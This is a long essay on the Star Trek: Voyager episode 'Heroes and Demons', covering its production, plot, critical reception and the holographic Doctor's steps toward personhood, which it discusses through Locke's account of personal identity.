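# Star Trek: Voyager's "Heroes and Demons" and the holographic Doctor's first steps toward personhood

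## The Doctor before the episode, and how the episode was made

"Heroes and Demons" is a first-season episode of the American science fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*. Naren Shankar wrote it, Les Landau directed it, and UPN first aired it on 24 April 1995. Robert Picardo plays its hero, the Doctor, who is the starship's holographic medical officer. In the story the Doctor leaves sickbay for the first time, enters a simulation of the Old English poem *Beowulf* to find three missing crewmates, and tries out a name. Earlier episodes had shown him complaining about how the crew treated him, but had not settled whether he was a person or a piece of equipment. In their planning notes, the producers leaned toward equipment.

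### A short-term program on a long voyage

Rick Berman, Michael Piller and Jeri Taylor created the series. Its two-hour pilot, "Caretaker", premiered on 16 January 1995, according to StarTrek.com's *"Caretaker" Original Script vs. Finished Pilot*. In the pilot, the starship Voyager is searching for a missing ship of the Maquis, a rebel group, when an energy wave throws Voyager 70,000 light years from the Federation, the union of planets that includes Earth. The journey home will take about 75 years, and Starfleet officers and Maquis rebels have to share the ship under Captain Kathryn Janeway.

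The violent passage also kills the ship's entire medical staff. Ensign Harry Kim, a young officer, switches on the Emergency Medical Hologram (EMH), a program that Starfleet installs to help out in a crisis. A hologram, in Star Trek, is a figure that a computer projects into a room and can make solid or insubstantial. Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia, has collected the EMH's specifications from across the series. Its designer, Lewis Zimmerman, gave it his own face. It holds the medical knowledge of every Federation world and more than five million surgical procedures, and it can learn and work out new treatments. It came with little personality, because nobody expected it to run for more than 1,500 hours, or about two months without a break. (That last figure comes up in "The Swarm", a third-season story. The audience of April 1995 knew only that the Doctor was a stopgap.)

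The Doctor can appear only where Voyager has holographic projectors, in sickbay and the holodeck. Elsewhere he can speak to people over the ship's communication channels, but he cannot walk down a corridor or join the others at a meal.

The holodeck is a room that simulates places and people with holograms. Crew members go there off duty to play holonovels, interactive stories in which the user takes a leading role. Voyager is short of fuel, but a line in the series' second episode, "Parallax", explains that the holodeck runs on a kind of energy that no other system can use. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2014), a long review of "Heroes and Demons", points to this line, which the reviewer thinks is a cop-out. ReviewBoy's *Heroes and Demons*, a fan review from 1995, explains that sickbay and the holodeck share their technology, so the crew can transfer the Doctor from one to the other without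 physically transporting him.

The Doctor's confinement worried the writers. Piller told the film magazine Cinefantastique (1996) that the character had seemed "fairly restricted" and that the producers did not know how to build stories around him. They had taken the idea of a self-aware hologram from two episodes of an earlier series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which a holodeck version of Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, comes to understand what he is. Taylor pictured the new character more narrowly, as an irritable emergency-room doctor, untrained in patient care, who expected to stitch people up and then vanish.

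### Switched on and off

Television writers work from a planning document called the series bible. In the passage that Cinefantastique prints, Voyager's bible introduces the Doctor as "not really a person, but a holographic figure". He is somewhat testy and arrogant, and the crew will tinker with his program to make him warmer, with mixed results. On that plan, his character would improve through other people's adjustments.

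Star Trek's characters had long used holodeck figures without a thought for their feelings: "We turn them on and we turn them off." Piller instead proposed to give one such figure self-awareness, let everyone go on treating it as before, and see what that did to its personality. He decided that the Doctor would defend himself, chiefly with a sharp tongue and jokes at his own expense. Picardo first turned the part down as "colorless, and kind of robotic" and auditioned for another role. Once cast, he came to see the Doctor much as Piller did, as a character with almost unlimited knowledge but no power over his own existence, whose main emotion was paranoia. Remarks like these explain what Piller and Picardo were aiming for, but what the Doctor is within the story has to be judged from the episodes.

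In "Parallax", Janeway discusses with her officers how to replace the dead chief medical officer. Neelix, an alien who has joined the ship as a guide, suggests the EMH. Tuvok, the security officer, and Tom Paris, the pilot, explain why the program is unsuitable, and the officers go on to discuss training crew members as field medics. The Doctor is among the last to hear that the Maquis have joined the crew, or that Neelix and his companion Kes have come aboard. A fault in his projection makes him shrink. According to Memory Alpha, anyone on the ship could start or stop his program at will during these first weeks, and most people regarded him as a tool. He was rude to them in turn, and he resented having to do menial work.

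"Eye of the Needle", a few episodes later, makes the grievance explicit. Kes, who has begun to study medicine with the Doctor, notices that patients talk past him, barely listen to him, and walk out of sickbay without switching him off. Whether the crew leave him running or shut him down, they assume he has no preference. Kes raises this with Janeway, who knows his bedside manner and agrees with some reluctance to give him partial control over his own activation.

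The episode's main plot shows how little his position has changed. The crew has found a wormhole, a shortcut through space, that may lead home. The Doctor is again the last to learn of it, and he would be left behind alone because his program can't be taken off the ship. In the end nobody leaves, since the wormhole opens twenty years in the past. The m0vie blog treats "Eye of the Needle" as the point where the others acknowledge him as a member of the crew. That reading is a little generous, because he still complains in the second season that no one tells him what is happening on the ship, and a captain could take back the control he was given over his off switch.

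He also has no name. At first he says he does not want one, but in "Eye of the Needle" he asks Kes to give him one. The scripts and the series bible called him Zimmerman, after his programmer, and ReviewBoy wrote in 1995 that everyone except the crew seemed to know he would end up with that name. Yet the producers could not decide how long to keep the question open, and they reshot some scenes that had used the name. Picardo still expected them to settle it by the end of the season. By August 1995 they seem to have dropped the name. The contents list for that month's issue of a British magazine, given in Memory Alpha's *Star Trek Monthly Issue 6*, has Taylor talking about "losing Zimmerman". The Doctor remained nameless partly because of the character's own story and partly because the production team had found that the audience enjoyed the mystery.

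### Three senses of "person"

Personhood is the status of being someone rather than something. The word covers at least three things here, and the Doctor's position in April 1995 is different for each.

One is self-understanding. The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic definition in a chapter on identity added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". For Locke, someone remains the same person as far as their consciousness reaches back to earlier thoughts and actions, while remaining the same human being depends on the continued life of the same body. His definition of a person doesn't require flesh, so the Doctor could meet it despite being made of projected light. He could also meet it despite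 being switched off. Locke considered how sleep and forgetfulness interrupt everyone's consciousness, and held that a being which wakes and recognises yesterday's actions as its own is still the same person. The Doctor likewise keeps his memories and grudges after each deactivation.

It is difficult to tell whether the Doctor reflects on himself, because a program could store a record of its past and produce complaints about it without thinking of itself as anything at all. A viewer can judge only from what he says and does. Anyone judging another mind is in the same position, but in the Doctor's case somebody also wrote the program to seem like a physician.

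How others treat the Doctor is separate from how he understands himself. Treating him as a person means speaking to him, telling him things, and counting his wishes as reasons for acting. People can treat something without self-understanding as a person, as a child does with a doll, or treat someone who has it as a tool, as a slave-owner does. Before "Heroes and Demons", Kes treats the Doctor as a person, Janeway has started to, and most of the crew has not.

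Legal status concerns the rights and offices that an institution recognises and will enforce. The early episodes show very little of either for the Doctor. In "Eye of the Needle" he rebukes a rude crew member by saying he is the chief medical officer, but according to Memory Alpha, no scene shows anyone appointing him. He has the title because he does the work and there is nobody else to do it.

### From "Star Trek with Vikings" to *Beowulf*

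The story that first took the Doctor out of sickbay began at a dinner between Shankar and Brannon Braga while *Voyager* was still in development. Shankar had been a story editor on *The Next Generation* during its last two seasons. He held a doctorate in applied physics and electrical engineering from Cornell and, according to the Online Archive of California, had also worked as Star Trek's science consultant. Braga, a former colleague, was joining the new series as a writer and producer. They wanted to move the Doctor onto the holodeck, and Shankar proposed a "Star Trek with Vikings" story for him there.

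Shankar was already sketching out the plot when he noticed that he was retelling *Beowulf*. In *The Literary Classic Star Trek's Producers Had Never Heard Of*, Snellgrove quotes his account of the pitch: a Viking village, people disappearing, everyone afraid, and then "this is Beowulf!" By his account, everybody in the room liked the premise, but nobody else had read the poem. Snellgrove does not say where the quotations come from, although the m0vie blog also reports Shankar's surprise at his colleagues. After noticing the similarity, Shankar deliberately worked lines and incidents from the poem into the script.

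It was the first script Shankar sold after *The Next Generation* ended, and the producers accepted it before Voyager began filming. He told Joe Nazzaro in *The Official Star Trek: Voyager Magazine* (issue 4, October 1995) that seeing his first draft reach the screen was "the best experience I've ever had as a writer". The Viking scenes did go through unchanged, but the script as a whole took two drafts, and most of the problems were in the alien half of the plot. Shankar had expected to lose the jokes, including the comic choice of the name Schweitzer, but all of them survived. The Lilly Library at Indiana University lists his final version, dated 2 February 1995, among Taylor's papers. According to Tor.com's rewatch column *Heroes and Demons* (2020), it was his only script for Voyager and his last for Star Trek.

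Piller had little to do with the episode. He had shaped the Doctor's voice through the first half-dozen episodes, then left the daily writing to launch *Legend*, a western with science fiction elements. The m0vie blog's reviewer thinks his absence shows, and finds a generic holodeck story that either of the two previous series could have used and that weakens the crew's isolation by letting them visit a piece of Earth. Taylor, by contrast, calls the idea "uniquely original" in TrekCore's *Heroes and Demons Behind the Scenes* and says it rose above the usual story of trouble on the holodeck. The reviewer is right about the setting, but the plot also depends on a hero who has never been outside one room, and neither earlier series had such a character in its regular cast.

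The production team built a forest and a great hall on a sound stage at Paramount, with backdrops to extend the view. Landau shot from a crane and used close-focus lenses to get wide pictures with a strong sense of depth. David Livingston, the supervising producer, said the departments enjoyed having myth and history to build on, whereas for most episodes they had to invent a world from nothing. The composer, Dennis McCarthy, finally used a piece he had written years before for a *Next Generation* episode about Robin Hood.

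Guides number the episode differently because some count the two-hour pilot as one episode and others count it as two. Reactor's *Star Trek* (2020), a column on the site formerly called Tor.com, lists "Heroes and Demons" as episode 11 of the season, with production number 112. Other guides list it as episode 12. The production numbers are also based on counting the pilot as two episodes.

The first broadcast had a Nielsen rating of 6.4, meaning that 6.4 percent of American households with a television watched it, and an 11 percent share, meaning 11 percent of those with a set on at the time. The episode ranked 74th among the week's programmes, and its rating was the series' lowest up to then. The next episode had the same rating and the last two of the season had lower ones, so the story itself probably didn't cause the low figure. Cinefantastique gave the episode four stars, half a star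 more than "Eye of the Needle". At that year's Primetime Emmy Awards, it was nominated for McCarthy's music and for the cinematography of Marvin Rush, who lost to Tim Suhrstedt of *Chicago Hope*.

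## The mission into the Beowulf story

### Three disappearances

Voyager is passing a protostar, a star that is still forming, and Janeway thinks its unusually intense light energy might make the ship's power converters more efficient. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, brings two samples aboard with the transporter, a machine that turns objects into energy and rebuilds them elsewhere. One sample fails to appear because of a gap in the beam that contains it. Torres's second attempt works, and nobody gives the gap much more thought. Janeway then suggests that Harry Kim could speed up the six-hour analysis. When she calls him, the computer reports that he isn't on the ship, although all the shuttles are empty and nobody has used the transporter without permission.

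Kim had gone to the holodeck to play the hero of *Beowulf*. First officer Chakotay and Tuvok find his program still running. They can't end it, and the safety controls, which normally stop weapons from injuring anyone, aren't working. Freya, the warrior daughter of King Hrothgar, tells them that a monster named Grendel has killed Beowulf, and her description of the dead man fits Kim. The two officers pose as his kinsmen and stand guard overnight in the king's hall. A glowing mass comes out of the walls. They ask the ship to beam them out, but interference blocks the signal, and they vanish too.

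Their last scans show a surge of photonic energy, or light. Torres and Janeway suspect that energy from the failed transport leaked into the holodeck and damaged the parts that convert matter, so that Grendel's entrance now turns people into energy. Paris argues that the missing men's patterns may still exist, and that someone has to go in and study the surge. Anyone who does might disappear the same way. He then thinks of the Doctor, who is already projected energy and has no body for the fault to convert.

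This argument covers only one danger, and it depends on a guess that a machine has broken down. Janeway goes further, with a promise that proves false on the first night. In a line quoted in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Voyager* (2012), she tells the Doctor that nothing on the holodeck can touch him unless he wants it to, since he can make himself insubstantial at will.

Janeway chooses the Doctor because he is a hologram, not for his skills or wishes, but accepting the mission is still up to him. She also lays a hand on his shoulder, which surprises him. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling, he isn't used to people treating him as a person.

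### Trees, elk and a sword

The Doctor prepares by reading *Beowulf*. Jim Wright, who wrote ReviewBoy's 1995 review, wondered why he didn't load the poem and its commentaries into the medical library and absorb them at once. That's a fair question, though knowing the whole story would have given him less to be nervous about. Before leaving, the Doctor admits to Kes that he has never even seen a sky. Juliette Harrisson, the classicist who wrote the Doux Reviews piece, hears real terror under his calm in this scene. He looks like a grumpy middle-aged man, but he has existed for only a few months and knows little besides medicine and a single room.

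In the forest, the Doctor touches a tree and smells the plants. They are projections, as he is, and he enjoys them as a human visitor might enjoy a real wood. Freya greets him as she greeted the two officers, by throwing a spear past his head. She shows him a mushroom that her people brew into a drink before battle. He identifies it as *Amanita muscaria* and warns her that it can cause sweating, convulsions and delirium. She agrees that it is poisonous, but says it strengthens those it doesn't kill.

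At the hall, Hrothgar repeats the gloomy speech he gave Chakotay and Tuvok, and his aide Unferth repeats his threats, because the program runs the same scenes for each new visitor. The two officers had talked Unferth out of a fight, but the Doctor accepts Freya's sword, finds it too heavy and drops it. After withstanding a few blows, he stops trying to fight, stands still and makes himself insubstantial. Unferth's sword passes through him and hits the floor so hard that Unferth hurts his hands, and the Doctor recommends ice. The Danes decide that the Doctor must be a sorcerer and that he will finally stop Grendel.

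The warriors give the Doctor a feast of elk, and he eats hesitantly, since he has never eaten before. Hrothgar asks about his childhood, which he never had. Asked for a tale of his great deeds, he describes how he dealt with an outbreak of measles on Voyager, and the warriors listen in bewilderment. Tim Lynch, a science teacher who reviewed the series as it aired, thought the joke would have worked in a quarter of the time. The story also shows something of how the Doctor sees himself. He has just read an epic and could have invented a dragon, but he bases his claim to be a hero on something from his own past. That fits Locke's idea of a person, although a program that searched its records for an achievement would have told the same story.

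When everyone else has gone to bed, Grendel appears as a glowing mass of tentacles. The Doctor keeps scanning until a tentacle seizes his arm, then calls frantically for the crew to pull him out. Paris, at the controls in sickbay, reports that he has him, "more or less" (TrekCore, *Heroes and Demons Quotes*). The Doctor stares in horror at his right arm, which now ends just above the elbow. The damage is easy to repair, and he soon has a new arm. But he has learned that he isn't safe on the holodeck, and that turning insubstantial doesn't protect him from a creature made of the same stuff as he is.

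### The captives on both sides

The scans the Doctor made before he panicked contain patterns like those of a nervous system. Torres and Paris begin to suspect that Grendel is alive, and perhaps intelligent. When the crew test one of the samples in engineering, it breaks out of its container, dodges every force field Torres puts in its way and leaves the ship. Outside, it joins a lattice of light that the sensors can detect only for a moment. They pick up three distinct energy patterns inside it, and Janeway concludes that these are Kim, Chakotay and Tuvok.

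Grendel is a photonic lifeform, a being made of light energy, and the samples are others of its kind. Voyager had captured them unknowingly, and Grendel took three of the crew in return. According to the official summary, reproduced as TrekCore's *Heroes and Demons Synopsis*, Grendel entered the ship through the gap in the transporter beam and took the monster's form on the holodeck. In the same summary, the Doctor realises that the samples held a lifeform. The longer accounts by Wright and by Keith DeCandido, in Tor.com's rewatch column, follow the scenes much more closely, and in both, the officers working from the Doctor's scans make that discovery. The Doctor brought back the evidence and lost an arm in the process.

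The creature never explains its actions, so Janeway infers its motive from the timing and the three patterns. She doesn't blame it for fighting back. She tells the Doctor that this is now a first contact, Starfleet's term for the first meeting with an unknown species, and instructs him to take the remaining sample to the holodeck and hand it over as a sign of good faith.

### The second mission

This time the Doctor has to stay solid so that he can hold a container, which means a blade can hit him, and the safety controls are still off. DeCandido doubts that a sword ever puts a hologram in real danger, and the quick repair of the Doctor's arm supports him. But the Doctor has just seen part of himself disappear after his captain assured him that nothing could touch him. Whatever the actual risk, he has reason to take it seriously, and he still agrees to go back.

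The Doctor tells Freya that the glowing container is a talisman against Grendel. Unferth accuses him of being in league with the monster and attacks him with a dagger, and Freya dies taking the blow. Unferth runs off with the container. The Doctor picks up Freya's sword, follows Unferth to the hall and threatens him with the blade and a lit torch until he gives up the container. He then tells Unferth that he will live only because the Doctor has "taken an oath to do no harm."

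Lynch thought this was probably the strongest scene in the episode. How to interpret the Doctor's restraint depends partly on what kind of oath he means. A human physician can break the oath, but according to Memory Alpha's *Emergency Medical program*, the EMH is programmed with the Hippocratic Oath and has to obey it. The entry relies on later stories, so viewers in 1995 had only the Doctor's word, and he talks about the oath as something he took. If his program made killing impossible, he had no real choice about sparing anyone. Yet he says that nothing else is holding him back, which sounds like a man who strongly wants to kill but has a stronger reason not to, although a program with a fixed rule and a convincing display of anger would look the same from outside.

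The rule also doesn't explain why he applies it to Unferth, a character in an entertainment program who, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. When Tuvok first met Freya, another character in the program, he tried to delete her. The Doctor treats Unferth as someone he could wrong, even though he is furious with him and Unferth is not his patient.

Then the Doctor calls Grendel. He has no contact with the bridge and doesn't know whether the creature understands speech. In Wright's paraphrase, the Doctor explains that the crew didn't know they were taking its people and will let them go freely. He opens the container before asking for his crewmates, so he would have had nothing left to bargain with if Grendel had left with the captive. Grendel vanishes, and the three men appear in the hall, with Kim still in Danish armour and very confused. When Janeway asks what is going on, the Doctor tells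 her that everything is fine now.

### What a medical program is for

Several of the Doctor's actions on the holodeck are ordinary medical practice. He recognises a toxic fungus, suggests ice for an injury and refuses to kill. His measles story is also about treating patients. A generous reading of his purpose could include the whole rescue, since three of the people in his care are missing.

Fighting a duel, passing off an alien as a talisman, threatening a man with fire and negotiating for hostages are much harder to fit into the job of a stand-in physician, which doesn't call for diplomacy. Going beyond a purpose isn't enough to make something a person, since a book can serve as a doorstop. But someone else chooses that use for the book, while the Doctor has to work things out alone on the holodeck. Janeway gives him the goal and the plan to return the sample. He decides to let Unferth's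 sword pass through him, finds a way to get the container back after the plan goes wrong, and chooses what to say to Grendel. Wright credits him with courage and growth. An EMH can learn, so some of that growth may be the design working as intended on problems its designer never considered.

### The poem turned round

In the Old English poem, Beowulf tears off Grendel's arm, and the monster goes home to die. The episode reverses this by having the monster take the Doctor's arm, which he returns to Voyager to replace. Shankar said in an interview quoted by Snellgrove that the script never mentions the reversal "but anybody who knows the poem" should find it funny.

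The ending also reverses the poem. In the translation in Ohio State University's *Beowulf 2*, Grendel attacks the Danes for twelve years and "wished for no accord" with any of them. Their counsellors can expect no payment for the dead, so Beowulf has to kill him. The Doctor's opponent accepts a fair exchange at once. In that respect it resembles Grendel's mother, who is also answering an injury to her own kind when she comes to the hall the following night. Brewminate's *Monsters and Heroes in Beowulf* describes how she kills one man, Hrothgar's closest adviser, to match the loss of her only son, and takes Grendel's severed arm home. Beowulf still goes after her, whereas the Doctor gives back what his side took.

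Unferth also appears in the poem, but there he attacks Beowulf only with words, mocking him over an old swimming contest. Beowulf replies with his own version of the feat, and the measles story is a comic equivalent of that boast. Shankar added Freya. The poem does give Hrothgar a daughter, Freawaru, but she is a minor figure.

In "From Anglo-Saxon to Angelina", a 2015 chapter on film versions of *Beowulf*, Stewart Brookes finds parts of the episode closer to the game *Dungeons & Dragons* than to history, and compares Freya to Éowyn, the warrior princess in *The Lord of the Rings*. Brookes says the pleasure is in watching a "surly, introverted, neurotic Doctor being forced to play the hero". In Haydock and Risden's *Beowulf on Film*, Risden discusses the episode in a chapter on modern difficulties with heroism. Risden calls the episode pulp television, but with a new twist for viewers who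 want "human interest even in electronic projections". Neither scholar claims much for the episode as an adaptation, and both find the Doctor the interesting part.

### A worn plot and a new hero

Television critics said much the same, with less patience. Lynch gave the episode "perhaps a 5" out of 10 and called it a dressed-up rerun. It combines two plots that Star Trek had used many times, a holodeck malfunction and a strange energy that turns out to be alive. "Emergence", a late episode of *The Next Generation*, had already combined them. He also disliked the invented science. To him, "high levels of photonic activity" around a star meant only that the star was bright, and "energy with biological components" meant nothing. He estimated that the script stretched twenty minutes of story to forty-five. Michelle Erica Green, reviewing the episode for TrekToday in 2004, also found the science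 nonsensical, though she enjoyed the Doctor's outing.

The m0vie blog's complaint that the story is generic is more about timing. The two previous episodes, "Prime Factors" and "State of Flux", had begun to explore the hard choices facing a crew cut off from home, and the reviewer considers "Heroes and Demons" a step backwards after them.

DeCandido concedes most of this. He calls the plot "bog-standard" and reports that his wife guessed the samples were alive the moment Torres beamed them aboard. He also objects that Paris, a pilot, leads the scientific discussion in front of his captain. Yet he loves the episode and gives it 7 out of 10, because the Doctor makes it "uniquely Voyager". He points to the Doctor's mix of excitement and dread on leaving sickbay, and to small moments such as his first mouthful of food. The To The Journey podcast episode *A Man Briefly Called Schweitzer* (2026)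 likewise credits elements that only this series had.

DeCandido's argument about originality is more convincing, and the m0vie blog's own concern with isolation supports it. If Voyager had been closer to home, Starfleet would have sent a new physician within weeks, and someone would have switched the EMH off. The Doctor is still running, and can be sent after Grendel, only because the ship is stranded. Lynch's criticism of the photonic energy still stands, though, and the twist is no harder to guess.

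## The name Schweitzer and the death of Freya

### Three names on a list

In "Eye of the Needle" the Doctor asked Kes to give him a name. By the time Janeway sends him after Grendel, he has narrowed his own list to three but still hasn't decided. Kes sees that he is nervous about the mission and suggests that he choose one before he goes. In the lines TrekCore quotes, she tells him that a name "might help you feel more like a Starfleet officer".

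Reviews and summaries differ on when the Doctor chooses his name. DeCandido writes that he settles on Albert Schweitzer during this conversation, and according to the official synopsis on TrekCore, Kes helps him select the name of a man he admires. According to the blog Trekkie Feminist, he reveals it only in the forest, when he introduces himself to Freya as Doctor Schweitzer. Both versions can be right if he decided in sickbay and first used the name with her. The episode never reveals the other two names.

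Kes is thinking about the Doctor's state of mind, and she takes it for granted that he has one. TrekCore's *Heroes and Demons Trivia* records her belief that holograms can be nervous just as humans can. She also treats a name as something that goes with a job. The ship's computer already has a label for him, but it would do little to make him feel like an officer. Memory Alpha gives it as "Emergency Medical Holographic Program AK-1 Diagnostic and Surgical Subroutine Omega 323".

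### A funny name and a serious man

Albert Schweitzer (1875–1965) was a theologian and organist from Alsace who took up medicine at thirty and in 1913 opened a hospital at Lambaréné, in what is now Gabon. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1952. He based his ethics on what he called reverence for life. He argued that anyone who feels their own will to live should respect the same will in other living things.

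The name Schweitzer suits the Doctor, who goes on to spare a killer and return a captive lifeform to its own kind, but this seems to be luck. Shankar told Joe Nazzaro that he picked it from a list of scientists and doctors because he thought it sounded funny. The episode plays the name for laughs in Hrothgar's hall, where a crowd of hairy Danes chants it. Wright saw a further irony in giving a famous humanitarian's name to the hero who comes to fight Beowulf's killer. Harrisson remarks that a Germanic name was handy for this trip.

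Within the story, the Doctor has a better reason for choosing the name than Shankar did. He picks a physician he admires, which suggests what kind of doctor he would like to be. Until now he had mostly complained that the crew undervalued the doctor he already was. But medicine is nearly all he knows, so a program searching its own files for a name would probably have come up with a physician's anyway.

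### A shield-maiden for the Doctor

Shankar added Freya to give the Doctor a love interest. Marjorie Monaghan plays her, and DeCandido and Harrisson both enjoyed the casting. Freya shares her name with a Norse goddess. Trekkie Feminist thinks the writers did a decent job with her, since she is a warrior, her father's men respect her, and she doesn't wait to be rescued.

Freya's past is inconsistent with *Beowulf*. According to TrekCore's *Episode Guest Characters*, she is proud of her victories over Scyld the Gar-Dane and the Heathobards. In the poem, Scyld founded Hrothgar's royal line and has been dead for generations, and Hrothgar's daughter is supposed to marry into the Heathobards to end a feud. The battles Freya remembers never happened, but the measles outbreak the Doctor boasts about did, feeble as the boast is.

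On the night of the feast, after the others have gone to bed, Freya tells the Doctor that she sometimes thinks she can foresee her own death in battle, and that she has begun to lose her courage. She asks whether he knows what it is to be "alone among many and unable to speak your fears" (as quoted by TV Tropes). He thinks he does. Wright counts her as only the second person he opens up to, after Kes. Earlier, Freya told him that his people must value him greatly, and he replied, "You would think so." Shankar was especially proud of that exchange.

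Part of Freya's most intimate confession is adapted from *Beowulf*. She says that fate often spares a doomed warrior whose courage holds. In the poem, Beowulf says almost the same thing when he answers Unferth's mockery, but he is talking about a warrior who is not doomed.

She then kisses the Doctor, his first kiss, and reminds him where she sleeps. In *Mark Watches 'Voyager'*, Mark Oshiro (2016), who otherwise loved the episode, was puzzled that the Doctor would be straight, or sexual at all. Oshiro attributes this to a fictional universe that assumes everyone is straight. The episode offers no other explanation, and according to Memory Alpha the original program had no reproductive organs because it had no need of them.

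The Doctor doesn't start the romance either. The blog Armchair Squid credits the episode with widening his capacity for relationships, but notes that others still initiate them, Kes on the ship and Freya on the holodeck. Freya's initiative isn't really about him, since the program casts whoever walks in as the hero. Earlier, she said Kim's eyes had "the burning gaze of a hero", and one of DeCandido's readers inferred that the holonovel must have been ready to make Kim the same offer.

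### "Farewell, Schweitzer"

On the second mission, Unferth attacks while the Doctor is holding the container and can't let a blade pass through him. Freya steps in front of the blade. As she dies, she calls it "a good death", gives the Doctor her sword and tells him to stop both Unferth and Grendel. He promises not to forget her. "Then I die happily with your name on my lips," she answers. "Farewell, Schweitzer." After she dies, he kisses her hand.

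Freya's sacrifice is a little odd, because she saw Unferth's sword pass harmlessly through the Doctor and joined in hailing him as a champion. As far as she knows, no blade can hurt him. Someone who loved him might have jumped in without thinking. She might also have done so because the story called for the shield-maiden to die for the hero, whatever he had shown her beforehand, and her premonition suggests that the holonovel may have included her death anyway. Its author can't have planned this death in detail, though, because the alien the Doctor carries in a jar isn't part of the Beowulf story, so Freya, or the program running her, had to improvise.

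The scene uses the comic name without a joke. Green doubted that the series could keep this up for long. A man who can be stabbed without bleeding is good for sight gags, she wrote, but the gags make it harder to believe that his attachment to anyone goes "deeper than his programming to show compassion for patients". The writers took some care over this here, placing the best gag of that kind, Unferth's wasted blow in the hall, well before the death. By the time Freya is in danger, the Doctor can't use the trick because of the container. Green's worry applies better to the missing arm, which the Doctor is horrified to lose but soon has back as good as new. A viewer may wonder why Freya's injury should matter more than an injury to him that is so easily repaired.

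### A name for the log

Back on the ship, Janeway tells the Doctor she is entering a commendation in her log for his exemplary performance and would like to put a name to it. He tells her he thought he had one, but it brings back a painful memory. He doesn't offer either of the other names on his list. Janeway assures him he will have more adventures.

The Doctor chose the name Schweitzer and then gave it up because of something that happened to him, which is the best evidence in the episode that he understands himself as someone with a past. This fits Locke's definition of a person, because the Doctor's reason makes sense only if he takes himself to be the one who held Freya. Declining the name was also his own idea, whereas nearly everything else in the naming story began with somebody else. Kes told him to choose a name, Freya made the choice matter, and Janeway was ready to write it down,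 so keeping it would have been the easy way to please his captain.

Harrisson finds the idea intriguing, and a neat use of an adult character with no name, but she objects to the Doctor changing his name every time he has an unhappy love affair, which is "probably not mentally healthy". Her objection assumes that he has a mind whose health matters. She cites *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a film in which former lovers pay to have their memories of each other erased. The comparison is a bit unfair to the Doctor at this point, because he keeps the memory and gives up only the name that keeps bringing it back. But he might have honoured Freya better by keeping the name she was so happy to die saying. People who have lost someone often disagree about whether to keep such reminders, such as a wedding ring worn for life.

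Green expected the Doctor's name to become a series-long gag, with him picking and discarding names. She didn't object to the gag itself, but she didn't want him "reduced to a running joke". Picardo later partly confirmed her prediction and defended the joke. In remarks quoted in a MetaFilter discussion of "Eye of the Needle", he calls the search for a name one of the Doctor's sweetest character arcs, and his failure to settle on one among the nicest jokes the writers came up with, since it gave them "a computer program that is indecisive". DeCandido thinks this first refusal is a sweet touch that makes up for some of the dithering over the next seven years. He has a point, because at the end of "Heroes and Demons" the Doctor has made a decision and can explain it.

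Wright thought Janeway was treating the Doctor as a valued member of her crew for the first time in this scene, a few episodes after not counting him as crew at all. That slightly understates what she did for him in "Eye of the Needle", but her manner has changed. She chats with him about the pleasures of meeting a new species and finding out what the two sides share, as she might with any officer back from a mission. *Trekkie Feminist* saw her as a dream boss.

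Janeway enters a commendation in the captain's log for her "Chief Medical Officer", as TrekCore's trivia page words it. This is about as close as the Doctor has come to official acknowledgement of that title, but it doesn't change his legal status. It gives him no rank, no right to refuse an order and no further say over his off switch. Institutions can honour someone, or something, without granting any rights. Britain's Dickin Medal has gone to dogs and pigeons for gallantry in war since 1943 without making any of them a legal person.

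### Two programs

The official synopsis says the Doctor is clearly moved by Freya's last word "although both are holograms". *TV Tropes* takes the opposite view, that it makes sense for him to treat the Danes as real people because he is a hologram himself. But being holograms tells us little about either character, since the same projectors also make the trees. The Doctor and Freya differ in their programs, which we can compare at several points in the episode.

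The Doctor drops Freya's sword the first time she hands it to him, but after her death he picks it up and uses it to corner Unferth. "He learned. He grew," Wright concluded, and gave the episode 8.25 out of 10. Oshiro explains that the Doctor had so much room to grow because he came with vast knowledge but without the experience that everyone else takes for granted. In the podcast *Heroes & Demons (VOY)*, Akin, Bettinelli and Sticha describe the episode as the first to turn him from "a blank slate to a person with possibilities". He already had grievances and a wish for a name, so he was hardly blank, but "possibilities" seems right. In January 2026 the hosts of To The Journey were still discussing the episode as the one that set the stage for his character, and they gave his choice of name its own chapter.

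Freya throws the same spear and issues the same challenge to everyone who comes through the trees. DeCandido praises the script for consistently treating her and the others as software. However, she remembers what happened to Beowulf, is overjoyed when Schweitzer comes back alive, and accepts his story about the talisman, so the program evidently keeps track of events while it runs. But she greets the next stranger the same way even after watching two kinsmen of Beowulf arrive and vanish.

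One reader of DeCandido's column asked why the Doctor, who must know that Freya can't really die, doesn't just run the program again. He could, but the story would return to their first meeting, and the woman he met would never have heard of him. For Locke, a person reaches back only as far as their memory does, so if Freya was a person at all, a restart would bring back someone else with her face. The promise not to forget binds only the Doctor, because after a restart nobody else would have anything to remember.

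This difference comes partly from how the crew use the two programs. The Doctor also has a stock greeting, "Please state the nature of the medical emergency." If someone had wiped his memory after each emergency, he would have met every patient much as Freya meets every visitor. The crew could still wipe it, and Janeway considers doing so in the third-season episode "The Swarm." He has become more than his greeting because the crew needed a doctor every day and let him keep his memories, while nobody has left Freya running for months to see how she would change.

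The Doctor's knowledge of what he is doesn't depend on running time. He knows that the forest is a simulation, that Freya is a character in it and that he is a projection himself, and he plans accordingly. Freya takes everything that happens as part of her world, so to her a man whom swords can't cut must be a sorcerer. Star Trek had already shown a similar character, the holodeck's Moriarty in *The Next Generation*, become aware of what he was after a crew member asked the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, the android officer. Freya shows no sign of such awareness in "Heroes and Demons", but nobody asks her anything that would reveal whether she could develop it. The Doctor, who was best placed to ask, plays along with the saga.

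### Grief and its causes

People often mourn fictional characters, as the Doctor mourns Freya, though it may seem foolish. The philosopher Colin Radford asked in 1975 how readers can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when they know she never existed. He thought the feeling was real but made no sense. A reader's tears are evidence about the reader, but they don't make Anna a person. Likewise, the Doctor's grief may reveal something about him, but it can't settle what Freya was.

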